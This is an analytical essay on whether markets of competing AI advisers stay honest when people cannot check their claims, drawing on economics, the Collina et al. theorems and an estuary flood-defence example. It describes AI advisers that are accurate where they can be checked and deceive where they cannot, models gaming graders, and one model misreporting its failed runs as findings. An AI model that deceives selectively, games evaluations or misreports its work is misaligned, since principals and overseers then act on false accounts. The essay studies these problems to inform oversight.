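# Whether markets of AI agents stay aligned when humans cannot check what the AIs say

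## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, and many of them already compete for paying users. Some people who think about AI safety hope this competition will keep the agents aligned. An AI is aligned with a person when it pursues what that person wants, even when nobody can check. But customers can reward only the honesty and skill they can recognise, and AIs may come to know far more than the people who hire them.

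Suppose that a city on an estuary has money for one flood defence. One AI recommends a barrier across the river mouth. Another recommends higher embankments, with farmland upstream left free to flood. Each has learned from more rivers, storms and broken dykes than any engineer could study in a lifetime. The two AIs agree on everything that the city's engineers can measure or look up, such as the height of the ground and the price of concrete. They disagree about which scheme would fail in a storm that may not come for sixty years, and neither can justify its view except by pointing to the mass of cases behind it. The council votes in the spring. (The puzzle is a close relative of one from a 2025 online exchange, about two AIs that contradict each other only where humans cannot check.)

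The council is the principal, the person or group that an AI acts for or advises. Each AI is an adviser, meaning it makes claims or recommendations that a principal acts on. The capability gap is how far an adviser's knowledge and skill exceed those of the people judging it. The forecast about the great storm is an uncheckable claim, one that the principal cannot test with acceptable effort and expense and in time to act on the result.

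### Market-like systems

A market-like system is one in which several AI agents compete for customers, payment or influence, and the people they serve keep some and drop others. Advisers for hire, like the two in the flood case, are the simplest form. In another form, the agents trade on people's behalf. One might buy a household's electricity or negotiate a lease, often against an agent working for the other side. The household sees only the deal it got, not the ones its agent passed up.

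AIs can also do useful work by reviewing other AIs, and rudimentary examples of this exist. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post of November 2026, a professor of entrepreneurship describes having Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 write a research paper and then giving the paper to GPT-6 Pro, a rival company's model, for peer review. The reviewer twice found problems that needed fixing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed the code of a working operating system. Neither case is quite a market, because no reviewer risked being replaced by a better one. A market-like system needs that risk, and it needs someone who can tell when a reviewer should be replaced.

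### The principal-agent problem

When someone hires an expert, the expert knows and does things that the client cannot see, and their interests may differ. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, with the client as principal and the expert as agent. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses the common example of a garage. The mechanic can tell which part has failed and the car's owner cannot, which is hidden knowledge. The owner also cannot see whether the mechanic changed the filter listed on the bill, which is hidden action. In the flood case, an adviser's private estimate of how the embankments would behave is hidden knowledge, and billing for ten thousand storm simulations after running a hundred would be hidden action.

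Watching the agent work prevents much of the hidden action but helps much less with hidden knowledge. A car owner who watches a mechanic replace a part still may not know whether it needed replacing. As the capability gap between an adviser and a reader widens, even a complete log of the adviser's work becomes less useful because the reader cannot follow it.

Where buyers can see quality, though, they do not need to watch anyone. They can simply leave. A short piece of standard reasoning gives the conditions. Say that a seller makes a profit of *m* on each visit and values the next visit at a fraction *δ* of the present one. A customer who keeps coming back is then worth *V* = *mδ*/(1 − *δ*) in future profit. Cheating brings the seller a one-off gain *g*, and with probability *q* the customer notices and never returns. Honesty pays as long as

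*qV* ≥ *g*.

With *m* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, the customer's future business is worth 90 to the seller. If cheating gains 30, the seller has no reason to cheat if the customer would notice at least one time in three. If the customer would notice only one time in twenty, the expected loss is 4.5, so the seller cheats. Rivals make the threat of leaving credible by giving a dissatisfied customer somewhere to go, but they also lower *m*, which makes the customer less valuable to keep.

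Customer choice also favors good sellers when no seller is calculating how to win business. Bakers who sell stale bread lose customers whatever their intentions, so after a few years most of the bakers still in business are decent. This selection matters for AI because developers and users constantly replace models that disappoint them. But it too depends on *q*, because customers cannot weed out a fault they never notice.

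### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by how easily buyers can judge their quality, in a scheme that Phillip Nelson began in 1970 and Michael Darby and Edi Karni extended in 1973. Buyers can judge the quality of a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before purchase. They can judge an experience good, such as wine, once they have consumed it. They cannot judge a credence good even after using it, and the usual example is car repair.

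Competition has worked well for experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues summarise a 2007 laboratory study by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which buyers decided whether to trust a seller, who could then deliver high or low quality. The market worked better when sellers could build a reputation, and better still when buyers could choose among sellers, because each seller then had a reason to deliver high quality now to attract buyers later. It made no difference whether buyers knew only their own past dealings with a seller or every seller's full history. These results may not carry over to credence goods, which Dulleck and colleagues studied in their own experiment.

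The term "credence good" has two definitions in the literature. Dulleck and colleagues adopt the one in which buyers can see how well off they end up but not whether they got what they needed. For example, a car owner can tell that the car runs after a repair, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. The other definition covers goods where buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they received it, such as organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. Advice from a far more capable AI can fit both definitions at once.

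Sellers of such goods can cheat in three ways. Overtreatment means selling more than the customer needs, undertreatment means selling too little to solve the problem, and overcharging means billing for work not done. On the estuary, the city might pay for a barrier twice as strong as it needs, get embankments that are too weak, or pay for simulations that nobody ran. A motorist will discover an inadequate repair on the drive home, but the city won't discover that its embankments are too weak until a storm comes.

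The buyer's own knowledge seems to matter too. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. We would expect this gap if surgeons exploited patients' ignorance, but it doesn't prove that they do, because doctors might differ from their patients in health or willingness to have surgery.

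### What the human can check, and when

The classification of goods needs some refining for advice, because one piece of advice contains many claims, and some are much easier to test than others.

Some claims the human can check now. The council's engineers can add up the adviser's budget or compare its map with a survey.

The human can check others later, or at a cost. If an adviser forecasts how far the ground will sink in the first winter of building, the city will know by spring whether the forecast was right. The city could also pay a second team to redo the river model. Such checks take skill as well as money, as a case from the Remote Labor Index shows. In this test, AI agents attempt real freelance projects and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A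 Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture that came from an image generator and did not show the crude 3D model delivered with it. Anyone could have discovered this by opening the model in the right software.

The center also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators. After calibration on older models, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans had passed 6.25 per cent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. That ranking is some help in a market, where a customer choosing between two advisers mainly needs to know which is better, but it is less help to a city that needs to know whether either plan is good enough.

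There are also claims that the human cannot check in time for the answer to matter. For example, a city might build a defence meant to withstand a flood that comes, on average, once in 200 years. The chance that no such flood arrives in the first thirty years is 0.995 to the power of 30, or about 86 per cent, so the council members who chose the defence will probably retire without learning whether they chose well. Even if the flood comes and the defence holds, the city won't learn whether the other plan would also have held, at half the price.

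Whether a claim can be checked depends on the principal's situation as much as on the claim. A council that votes in spring cannot check a forecast about the next five years, but a council that can wait six years can. A richer city can test more claims than a poorer one. An uncheckable claim can therefore still have evidence for or against it, and much of the disagreement about AI markets is about how many important claims people will be unable to check when they have to act on them.

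### Ignorant advisers and dishonest ones

Bad advice can come from an adviser that does not know the truth or from one that knows it and advises otherwise.

An adviser can be sincere and still mislead people through ignorance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the research group Epoch AI, which gave AI models tasks from its own daily work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Nothing in the episode suggests that Astra intended to mislead, but a reader who trusted its write-up would have formed a false belief.

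An informed but dishonest adviser is a harder problem, because it can choose where to be wrong. It can answer every question the principal can check accurately, build an excellent record, and mislead only about the great storm. Ignorance is usually easier to detect, because an adviser that understands rivers poorly will tend to get some of the small, testable forecasts wrong too. Several results on testing or choosing experts deal only with ignorance, and they may fail against an adviser that knows which of its claims anyone will check.

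A system can be dishonest in this sense without malice or even a plan, if the information inside it supports one conclusion and its advice supports another. Training can produce this by rewarding whatever pleases the evaluator. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user had intended. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. The false bathroom picture is also hard to classify, because the deliverable was misleading but nobody can tell from the files whether anything in GPT-5.5 amounted to knowing that it was.

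### How capable AI is in late 2026

AI already surpasses most specialists in some fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and a 30-hour formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among the results of pre-release testing.

AI agents are quickly getting better at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects, which took people 29 hours on average. In October 2025 the best AI did 2.5 per cent of them as well as the professional. *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reported that by 10 November 2026 the figure for Fable 5.2 was 41.3 per cent, almost double the next model's. The agents do best at sound, images, reports and sorting data. They do worst where many files have to fit together,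 as in building drawings or a 3D model of a house, and a flood defence involves a lot of that kind of work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. They had also dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

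So the capability gap is wide in some subjects and reversed in others. The advisers in the flood case are still hypothetical, but some AI work is already hard to check because there is so much of it. The research paper described by One Useful Thing took less than an hour of the professor's time and came to 182 pages, and no human has fully checked its results. Errors are also becoming harder to spot. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test on long office projects in which weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could catch only by piecing together several sources.

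### Three positions

People who have thought about this question fall roughly into three camps. The first thinks competition will keep AI advisers honest, because most claims become checkable sooner or later and customers will leave advisers that misled them. The second thinks all incentives fail once the capability gap between AIs and humans is wide enough, because people can't reward or punish advice they can't judge. The third relies on designed rules, such as liability (a duty to remedy a failure, enforced by someone who can establish that it occurred), and wants them in place early, while humans can still check much of what the AIs say.

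## The case that competition keeps AI advisers honest

People have long hired experts they cannot judge, and economists have studied the results. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this research gives no reason to expect disaster when the expert is a very clever AI.

### What research on human agents predicts

Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described a slow catastrophe. In Christiano's account, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, but helps much less with other goals. An AI can learn by trial and error how to win someone's vote, but not how to help that person work out who deserves it. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and investors would surround themselves with advisers who made them feel successful. People would lose control of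 society, with no single moment when everyone could see it happening.

Hanson saw this as a principal-agent problem, whose costs economists call agency rents and agency failure. An agent earns an agency rent when it can charge extra because neither the principal nor other agents can see everything it knows and does. Agency failure is the shortfall between what the principal gets and what a perfect agent would have delivered. Hanson thought it plausible that both grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If so, and a city gains 10 million from an adviser but loses 2 million to the adviser's self-interest, an adviser twice as useful would bring in 20 million and cost 4 million, leaving the city better off. Christiano's story, as Hanson read it, requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up far worse off, and Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support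 that.

In the literature, agents are harder to manage when their knowledge and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, outcomes are noisy, the parties are impatient or risk-averse, the agent is hard to replace, or agents can easily coordinate. Greater intelligence is not one of these conditions. Most models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses they predict still tend to be modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by picking an abler minister, or when all the candidates become abler, and Hanson suspects the opposite. Those who think AI is different should have to show why.

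Some items on the list favour competition among AIs. Developers can copy an AI cheaply, so no adviser has to be unique, and a rival AI can understand things that the principal can't. But these advantages depend heavily on all else being equal. An adviser that knows far more than the council also has far more hidden knowledge, and a storm sixty years away is a very noisy outcome by which to judge its advice. The young monarch can also consult uncles, bishops and ambassadors who understand the ministers' business as well as the ministers do, whereas on the hardest questions a council that hires AIs may have only other AIs to consult.

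Economists' tools seem to fit misbehaving AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies them to scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. It argues that new terms such as "deferred subversion" describe things already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested parties. But a shared vocabulary doesn't establish how large the losses will be.

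### Contracts and weak principals

In *And the AI would have got away with it too*, Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it. He concluded that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AIs from doing the same.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the research, consulted economists who work on contracts, and confirmed that most models assume a principal who can write a contract and a court that will enforce it. That assumption fails if AIs become too powerful for human institutions to punish. But they did not think this was the main weakness in Hanson's argument, partly because people would soon stop using AIs that they could not hold to a contract. One reader called this plausible but debatable, and it requires people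 to notice the breach. A city can sign a contract for honest advice about the great storm, but a court can enforce it only if someone can show that the advice was dishonest.

Carlier and Davidson were more troubled by how rarely economists had modelled a principal weaker than the agent. After an extensive search, they found two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. So they have not found that smarter agents are worse, but they have hardly studied agents who are smarter than their principals. Small changes to the models' assumptions can also change the results.

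Nearly all of these models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine invents a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model whose principal already knows about the catalyst can't help anyone estimate the chance of such a surprise.

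None of this shows that Christiano's scenario is right, either. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that it needs only ordinary agency rents, which AIs would save up and later turn into influence. Carlier and Davidson also noted that competition might hold those rents down, because copying an AI is much easier than training another worker. Hanson answered in the comments that people can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any field of theory, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He said critics who think this matters should build the models. That seems fair, but it means the older literature provides little evidence for or against AI advisers, and supporters of competition need a model in which the AIs know more than the user and have different goals.

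### A market of misaligned AIs

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user, Alice, who must choose an action *a*. The best choice depends on a state of the world *y* that she cannot see. Her utility *u_A*(*a*, *y*), a number between 0 and 1, measures how good the result is for her. She can talk to *k* AIs, all called Bob. Bob number *i* has its own utility *U_i*(*a*, *y*), which also depends on Alice's action. Alice has some private evidence, and the Bobs have some that she lacks.

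Each Bob first commits to a conversation rule, which specifies what he will say for any evidence he has and any conversation so far. In practice this could mean deploying a model with fixed weights. Alice sees all the rules and decides how to question the Bobs. Then a case comes up, they talk, and she acts. Collina and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of rules where no Bob could gain by changing only his own rule, and ask how well Alice does in them.

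Their central assumption is that Alice's utility lies close to the convex hull of the Bobs' utilities. The convex hull of some points is everything that weighted averages of them can reach. For two points it is the line between them. In symbols, there must be weights *w_i* ≥ 0 that sum to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

| *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w_k* *U_k*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u_A*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ *ε*

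for every action and every state. The number *ε* is the alignment error of the whole market. No single Bob has to be close to Alice, and she does not have to know the weights.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults medical AIs. Each AI prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also favours drugs made by its sponsor. In a numerical example, there are two drugs, P and Q, and each works better for half of the patients. The right drug is worth 0.7 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.5. The AI from P's maker starts from the doctor's value, then adds 0.2 if she prescribes P and subtracts 0.2 if she prescribes Q. The AI from Q's maker does the reverse.

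| Patient and prescription | Doctor | P's AI | Q's AI | Average of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs P, gets P | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Needs P, gets Q | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Needs Q, gets P | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Needs Q, gets Q | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Each AI's utility is highest when every patient takes its sponsor's drug, but the average of the two AIs' utilities matches the doctor's utility exactly, so *ε* is zero.

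This gives one of the AIs a reason to be honest. Suppose that both keep quiet and the doctor, who can't tell the patients apart, prescribes P to everyone. She gets 0.6 on average, P's AI gets 0.8 and Q's AI gets 0.4. If Q's AI now reveals which patients need which drug, the doctor and both AIs each get 0.7. Q's AI gains 0.3 and P's AI loses 0.1. Their average gain is 0.1, the same as the doctor's, because the AIs' utilities average out to hers. Anything that helps her must therefore help at least one of them. Q's AI would do better still with a slanted account that led her to prescribe Q to almost everyone, but then P's AI would gain by correcting it.

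If both AIs instead have the bias of P's AI, perhaps because P's maker sponsors both, each values the four outcomes at 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. Any weighted average of their values is the same, so it is 0.2 too high for P and 0.2 too low for Q. Changing *c* raises or lowers every value together, so reducing one error increases the other, and *ε* stays at 0.2. If the doctor prescribes P to everyone, both AIs get 0.8. If either told her the truth, both would get 0.7. Neither has any reason to tell her, and adding ten more AIs with the same bias would not change that.

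In general, write each AI's utility as *U_i* = *u_A* + *b_i* + *s*, where *b_i* is its own bias and *s* is the shared bias, the part that all the AIs have in common. A weighted average of the utilities is

*u_A* + (*w*₁*b*₁ + … + *w_k* *b_k*) + *s*.

The right weights may cancel the individual biases, but no choice of weights removes *s*. It is harmless only if it is the same for every action and state, because *c* can then absorb it.

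Opposed sponsors are one way to satisfy the condition. Another is for every developer to aim at Alice's interests and miss at random. If the misses are independent and average out to zero, a standard inequality gives a number of AIs that is enough for the simple average to come within *ε* of her utility:

*k* > [ln(2*nm*) − ln *δ*] / (2*ε*²),

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of actions and states and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. With two drugs, two kinds of patient, an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, 254 AIs are enough. Fewer will do if the developers miss by only a little. But only a few companies train the leading models, and systems that learn from much the same text and similar human ratings may well miss in the same direction.

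### Three guarantees for the user

The first theorem covers cases in which a single perfectly aligned AI could lead Alice to her best action. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium among the misaligned Bobs, she gets at least what the aligned AI would have given her, minus 2*ε*. The proof extends the reasoning about the doctor. Any Bob could switch to the rule that an aligned AI would use. Alice would act on the same information in the same way whichever Bob provided it, so the result of the switch does not depend on which Bob makes it. In equilibrium no Bob gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities does not rise. That average is within *ε* of Alice's own utility, apart from the constant, so the switch could raise her utility by at most 2*ε*. With opposed sponsors she loses nothing. With the shared bias, the guarantee is empty because the theorem allows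 a loss of 0.4, while the doctor in the example could lose only 0.2 even by giving every patient the wrong drug.

The second theorem demands less of Alice's reasoning. She reports her honest estimate of each action's value at every round, and at the end she picks an action at random, favouring those with higher estimates. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power *λ* times its estimated value, so with a large *λ* she nearly always picks the one she rates highest. Choosing at random lowers her expected utility by at most ln(*n*)/*λ* for *n* actions, or about 0.07 with two drugs and *λ* = 10. Her loss also grows with *ε* and with errors in her estimates. To keep those errors small, Collina and colleagues assume that her evidence and the AIs' are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful, as with two thermometers in the same room. The published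 worst-case bounds require about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that her estimates for two drugs are within 0.1 of the truth 95 per cent of the time, though a real conversation might settle far sooner.

In the third theorem, Alice compares the Bobs beforehand and uses only the one with the highest expected value to her, much as a company might try several AI providers and sign with the best. She again gets within 2*ε* of what an aligned AI would provide, without any assumption about how the evidence fits together. The Bobs care about what Alice does whether or not she picks them, and they do not compete for fees. A rejected Bob makes her a better offer whenever he would prefer the result to what the current favourite is steering her towards.

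The Bobs also have to respond to one another, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. One Bob is a prosecutor who prefers convictions and the other is a defence lawyer who prefers acquittals, and their utilities add up exactly to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just credible enough for an acquittal. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of the maximum of 2. So consulting several AIs with opposed biases is not enough if each was designed as though it were the only one.

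### Tests on data and in simulation

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of AIs can match a person better than any single AI does. For moral judgements they used 1,000 scenarios from a dataset called ETHICS. In place of a human they used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, prompted to answer like an ordinary person with common sense. They had another model rephrase the prompt in 100 ways, which gave them 100 slightly different AIs. The best weighted average of these AIs had about 52 per cent less error than the best single AI. For films they used real ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and the reduction was about 71 per cent, or 75 per cent if the weights did not have to sum to 1. They found similar patterns when they replaced the rephrased prompts with distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of action films.

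The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains the answers that people and nine language models gave to American opinion polls. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people for each group of questions and tried to reproduce each person's answers by mixing the models' answers. The best mixture with non-negative weights consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

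These results support the idea that useful mixtures exist, at least for questions with known answers. Collina and colleagues used known answers to choose the weights, then tested those weights on other questions from the same dataset. A simple average, which needs no answers, did worse on MovieLens than the best single AI. This suggests that the AIs shared some errors, since independent errors should have largely averaged out. Collina and colleagues also report the average squared error, whereas the theorems need the error to be small for every action and state. A mixture with a low average error could match a city's wishes in a thousand ordinary situations and still be badly wrong about the great storm.

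To study the equilibria, Collina and colleagues simulated a simple version of the game in which Alice picks one AI. They used two invented tables of utilities and one based on MovieLens, each with five or six Bobs. Every Bob began by offering the advice that suited him best. Alice picked the most useful offer, and the other Bobs took turns making offers that were better both for her and for themselves, until none could make another. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for Alice. Even in that equilibrium, she never did worse than the theorem allows, though in some cases she did no better. In about a quarter of the MovieLens groups, the bidding left her better off than the worst equilibrium. Adding a second Bob usually helped her a lot, which is encouraging for a market with few sellers. But in every run, Alice knew exactly how much each offer was worth to her.

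### What Alice has to know

She has to know the Bobs' conversation rules. In the model, this knowledge takes the place of fact-checking. If she knows that an AI says "build the barrier" only when the barrier is best, that sentence is all she needs. Collina and colleagues note that real users learn such rules indirectly, from an AI's past answers. This can work for checkable claims, such as forecasts of sinking ground. For the great storm, the council might learn that an adviser had recommended barriers to 300 other cities, but not what its evidence showed in each case, so it could not tell an AI that recommends barriers when they are best from one that recommends them whenever a contractor profits.

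Alice must also share a prior with the Bobs, which means that before anyone looks at the evidence, they all agree on how likely every combination of evidence and outcome is. The council would have to know how often each pattern in the AI's millions of river records goes with a broken embankment. The AI is worth consulting largely because it has this information and the council doesn't.

To pick a single AI, Alice needs to know the expected value of using each one. A three-year trial would almost certainly end without a great flood. The council would then rank the advisers on their budgets, maps and small forecasts, and the advisers would compete to do well on those.

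So when Alice can't check a claim, she lacks most of the knowledge that the theorems assume she has. She may still benefit from the conflict between the AIs. If one works for a firm that builds barriers and the other for a firm that builds embankments, each has a reason to point out what the other leaves out, and Alice may find it easier to follow that criticism than to discover the problem herself. The proofs don't cover a user who can follow only part of the criticism.

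Collina and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They assume that Alice draws correct conclusions from what she hears, and that the AIs reach an equilibrium that would be very hard to compute. They also assume that the AIs can't change their rules after committing to them, which suits models with fixed weights better than agents that remember and adapt. Their Alice stands for users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to users who want different things by giving each user a separate set of weights. One group of providers could then meet the condition for many people at once, but any bias shared by all the providers would remain.

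### Letting buyers choose the oversight

Another argument for markets applies even if nobody knows in advance how to supervise AI. It concerns "marketic agents", AIs whose decisions come from a market inside them. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes how one could work. Many small programs bid for the right to act next. The winner pays its bid to the previous holder, acts, collects any reward and sells the right to the next winner. A program that leaves things in a better state can sell the right for more, so useful programs accumulate money and useless ones run out. The reward could come from a fixed formula or from human consumers bidding for the results they want.

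Supporters argue that competition makes AI advisers safer because human buyers will prefer information vetted by any oversight method that works. Buyers will move their money to that information as soon as the method appears, so the AIs will learn to expect that what earns money today may not earn it tomorrow. Nobody therefore has to specify the right reward at the start. One objection is that buyers will pay for whatever is labeled "good". Supporters reply that most market failures come from transaction costs, many of which designers can remove from a virtual market. They accept that buyers' lack of information is a cost that someone still has to deal with.

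A post called *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* suggests how competition could keep AI advisers honest. Information is hard to sell because a buyer who has inspected it already has it. An AI can solve this problem by reading the information for the buyer, deciding whether to buy it, and then forgetting it. Other sellers can offer the AI information that helps it judge the first seller's claims. If a manufacturer advertises that only 5 of its 1,000 appliances failed a test, a rival can sell the fact that the industry average is 1 in 1,000. The same scheme could train an AI, with human raters as the buyers and the AI's earnings as its reward.

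*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that inspection alone is not enough, using an example that fits the estuary. Suppose that the city puts the chance of an embankment failing at 10 per cent. A seller has a soil survey that would raise this estimate to 40 per cent, and knows something about how the survey was done that would lower it again to 20 per cent. The city pays according to how much the information improves its forecast on a logarithmic scale. If the embankment fails, the survey alone counts as an improvement of ln(0.4/0.1), about 1.39, and the survey with its context as ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.69. The seller therefore earns more by leaving out the context, even though everything it discloses is true.

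Their remedy is to let others sell the missing context before the purchase goes through, and to let the buyer keep it for the final decision. A buyer who forgets the context too early can choose badly. For example, someone who remembers that legumes are toxic but forgets that boiling removes the toxins may eat rice when boiled legumes would have been healthier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who does not yet know what sellers will offer should expect to do at least as well with their procedure as with any other in a broad class. The proof assumes that the buyer reasons perfectly from a prior that everyone shares, much as Alice does. They describe their version for training AIs as still imperfect.

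The procedure also needs someone who has the missing context and gains by selling it. If every AI that understands the soil survey would rather the city built a barrier, none of them may ever offer that context. Buyers would then have to notice that their method of oversight was failing. That may be easier than judging a single piece of advice, because they can test a method on many old cases. The city could run it on a thousand river schemes whose outcomes it knows and count how often it led to the better choice. But an adviser that recognised the old cases could give the full context in those and leave it out only in new ones.

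## The case that incentives fail once humans cannot check

An adviser that was honest about every old case and misled people only about new ones would have the same record as one that was always honest. Critics of the market approach think competition can't solve this problem, however many rivals take part, because customers can respond only to what they see.

The puzzle behind the flood example comes from comments on *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *The Problem* argues that AI far more capable than people would very likely pursue the wrong goals. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that people would have AI representatives well before such AI existed, much as they now have lawyers and financial advisers. The commenter thought people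 with a choice would tend to pick faithful advisers, even if information about which ones had been faithful came late and was unreliable.

Another commenter replied by asking how people should decide which of two AIs to trust if the AIs contradict each other only where humans cannot check. Defenders of markets answered that AIs that disagree about the distant future will usually disagree about something sooner, and that advisers build up reputations. The objector thought two AIs might still agree about everything testable within three months but disagree about what an action would lead to in five years.

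### Identical observations earn identical rewards

The objection rests on a short argument:

1. Whatever people pay an adviser, or do to punish it, depends on what they observe.
2. On some questions, an honest adviser and a dishonest one would give people the same observations.
3. The two therefore earn the same reward, and selection cannot favour the honest one.
4. If the dishonest adviser also gains something that people do not observe, it does better overall.

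Let *R*(*o*) be the reward people give after observing *o*, and let *P*(*o* | H) and *P*(*o* | D) be the chances of that observation with an honest and a dishonest adviser. An honest adviser's expected reward is the sum of *P*(*o* | H)*R*(*o*) over everything people might observe, and a dishonest adviser's is the sum of *P*(*o* | D)*R*(*o*). If *P*(*o* | H) = *P*(*o* | D) for every *o*, the two sums are equal, whatever the formula for *R*. Bonuses, fines and star ratings make no difference, because they depend on what people observe. A dishonest adviser with a hidden gain *g* gets the same sum plus *g*.

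"The same observations" can include different answers. One adviser on the estuary says "barrier" and the other says "embankments", but the council can't tell which answer is honest. If it initially thought each adviser was equally likely to be honest, and everything it has seen since was equally likely whichever one was honest, it should still give them equal odds when it votes.

Selection does no better than the council. Suppose half of all advisers are honest, and customers and developers keep whichever ones earn most. If dishonesty brings no hidden gain, the honest share has no tendency to rise or fall. But if dishonesty lets an adviser grow 1 per cent faster in each round of selection, the honest share falls from a half to about 5 per cent after 300 rounds, even if nobody intends it.

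This is compatible with the research on human agents Robin Hanson relied on. In the usual models of hidden action, the outcome is noisy but still depends on what the agent did, so a principal can get better work by paying for good outcomes. The same models imply that pay can't encourage honesty if nothing the principal sees before paying depends on it. So Hanson and the objector can both accept the theory and disagree about how often AI advisers will work under those conditions.

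### How large a penalty would have to be

People may still catch a dishonest adviser occasionally. The earlier condition for repeat custom then extends to any penalty *P*. With *p* as the chance of detection, honesty pays only when

*pP* > *g*.

With a gain of 5 and a detection chance of 10 per cent, any penalty above 50 deters cheating. The penalty must exceed 5,000 if the chance is 0.1 per cent, and 5 million if it is one in a million. Losing a customer is rarely a penalty that large. At a detection chance of 0.1 per cent, the expected loss from losing the customer worth 90 in the earlier example is only 0.09.

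As the chance of detection falls towards zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit, but real penalties are capped. A company can lose no more than it owns, and people can delete a model only once. If the worst available penalty is 200,000, it deters this adviser only while the chance of detection is above one in 40,000. The necessary penalty is no smaller when the adviser lies repeatedly, even though people have more chances to catch it. At a detection chance of 0.1 per cent, an adviser that lies until someone catches it will tell 1,000 lies on average and gain 5,000 from them, so the penalty still has to exceed 5,000.

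Delay also weakens penalties. Suppose the adviser's developer values money a year from now at nine-tenths of money today. A penalty of 5,000 that is certain to arrive in sixty years is then worth about 9 to the developer today. This still exceeds the gain of 5, but only if the flood comes on schedule, someone proves that the advice was dishonest and the developer still exists.

Mistaken accusations cause a further problem. If people wrongly punish an honest adviser with probability *f*, honesty pays only when

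(*p* − *f*)*P* > *g*.

Suppose people catch 0.1 per cent of lies and also punish 0.05 per cent of honest answers. The penalty must now exceed 10,000. At that level an honest adviser expects to lose 5 per answer to mistaken punishment, so it might well prefer not to advise anyone. When honest and dishonest advice look the same, people punish both equally often, so *p* equals *f*, the left side is zero, and no penalty is large enough.

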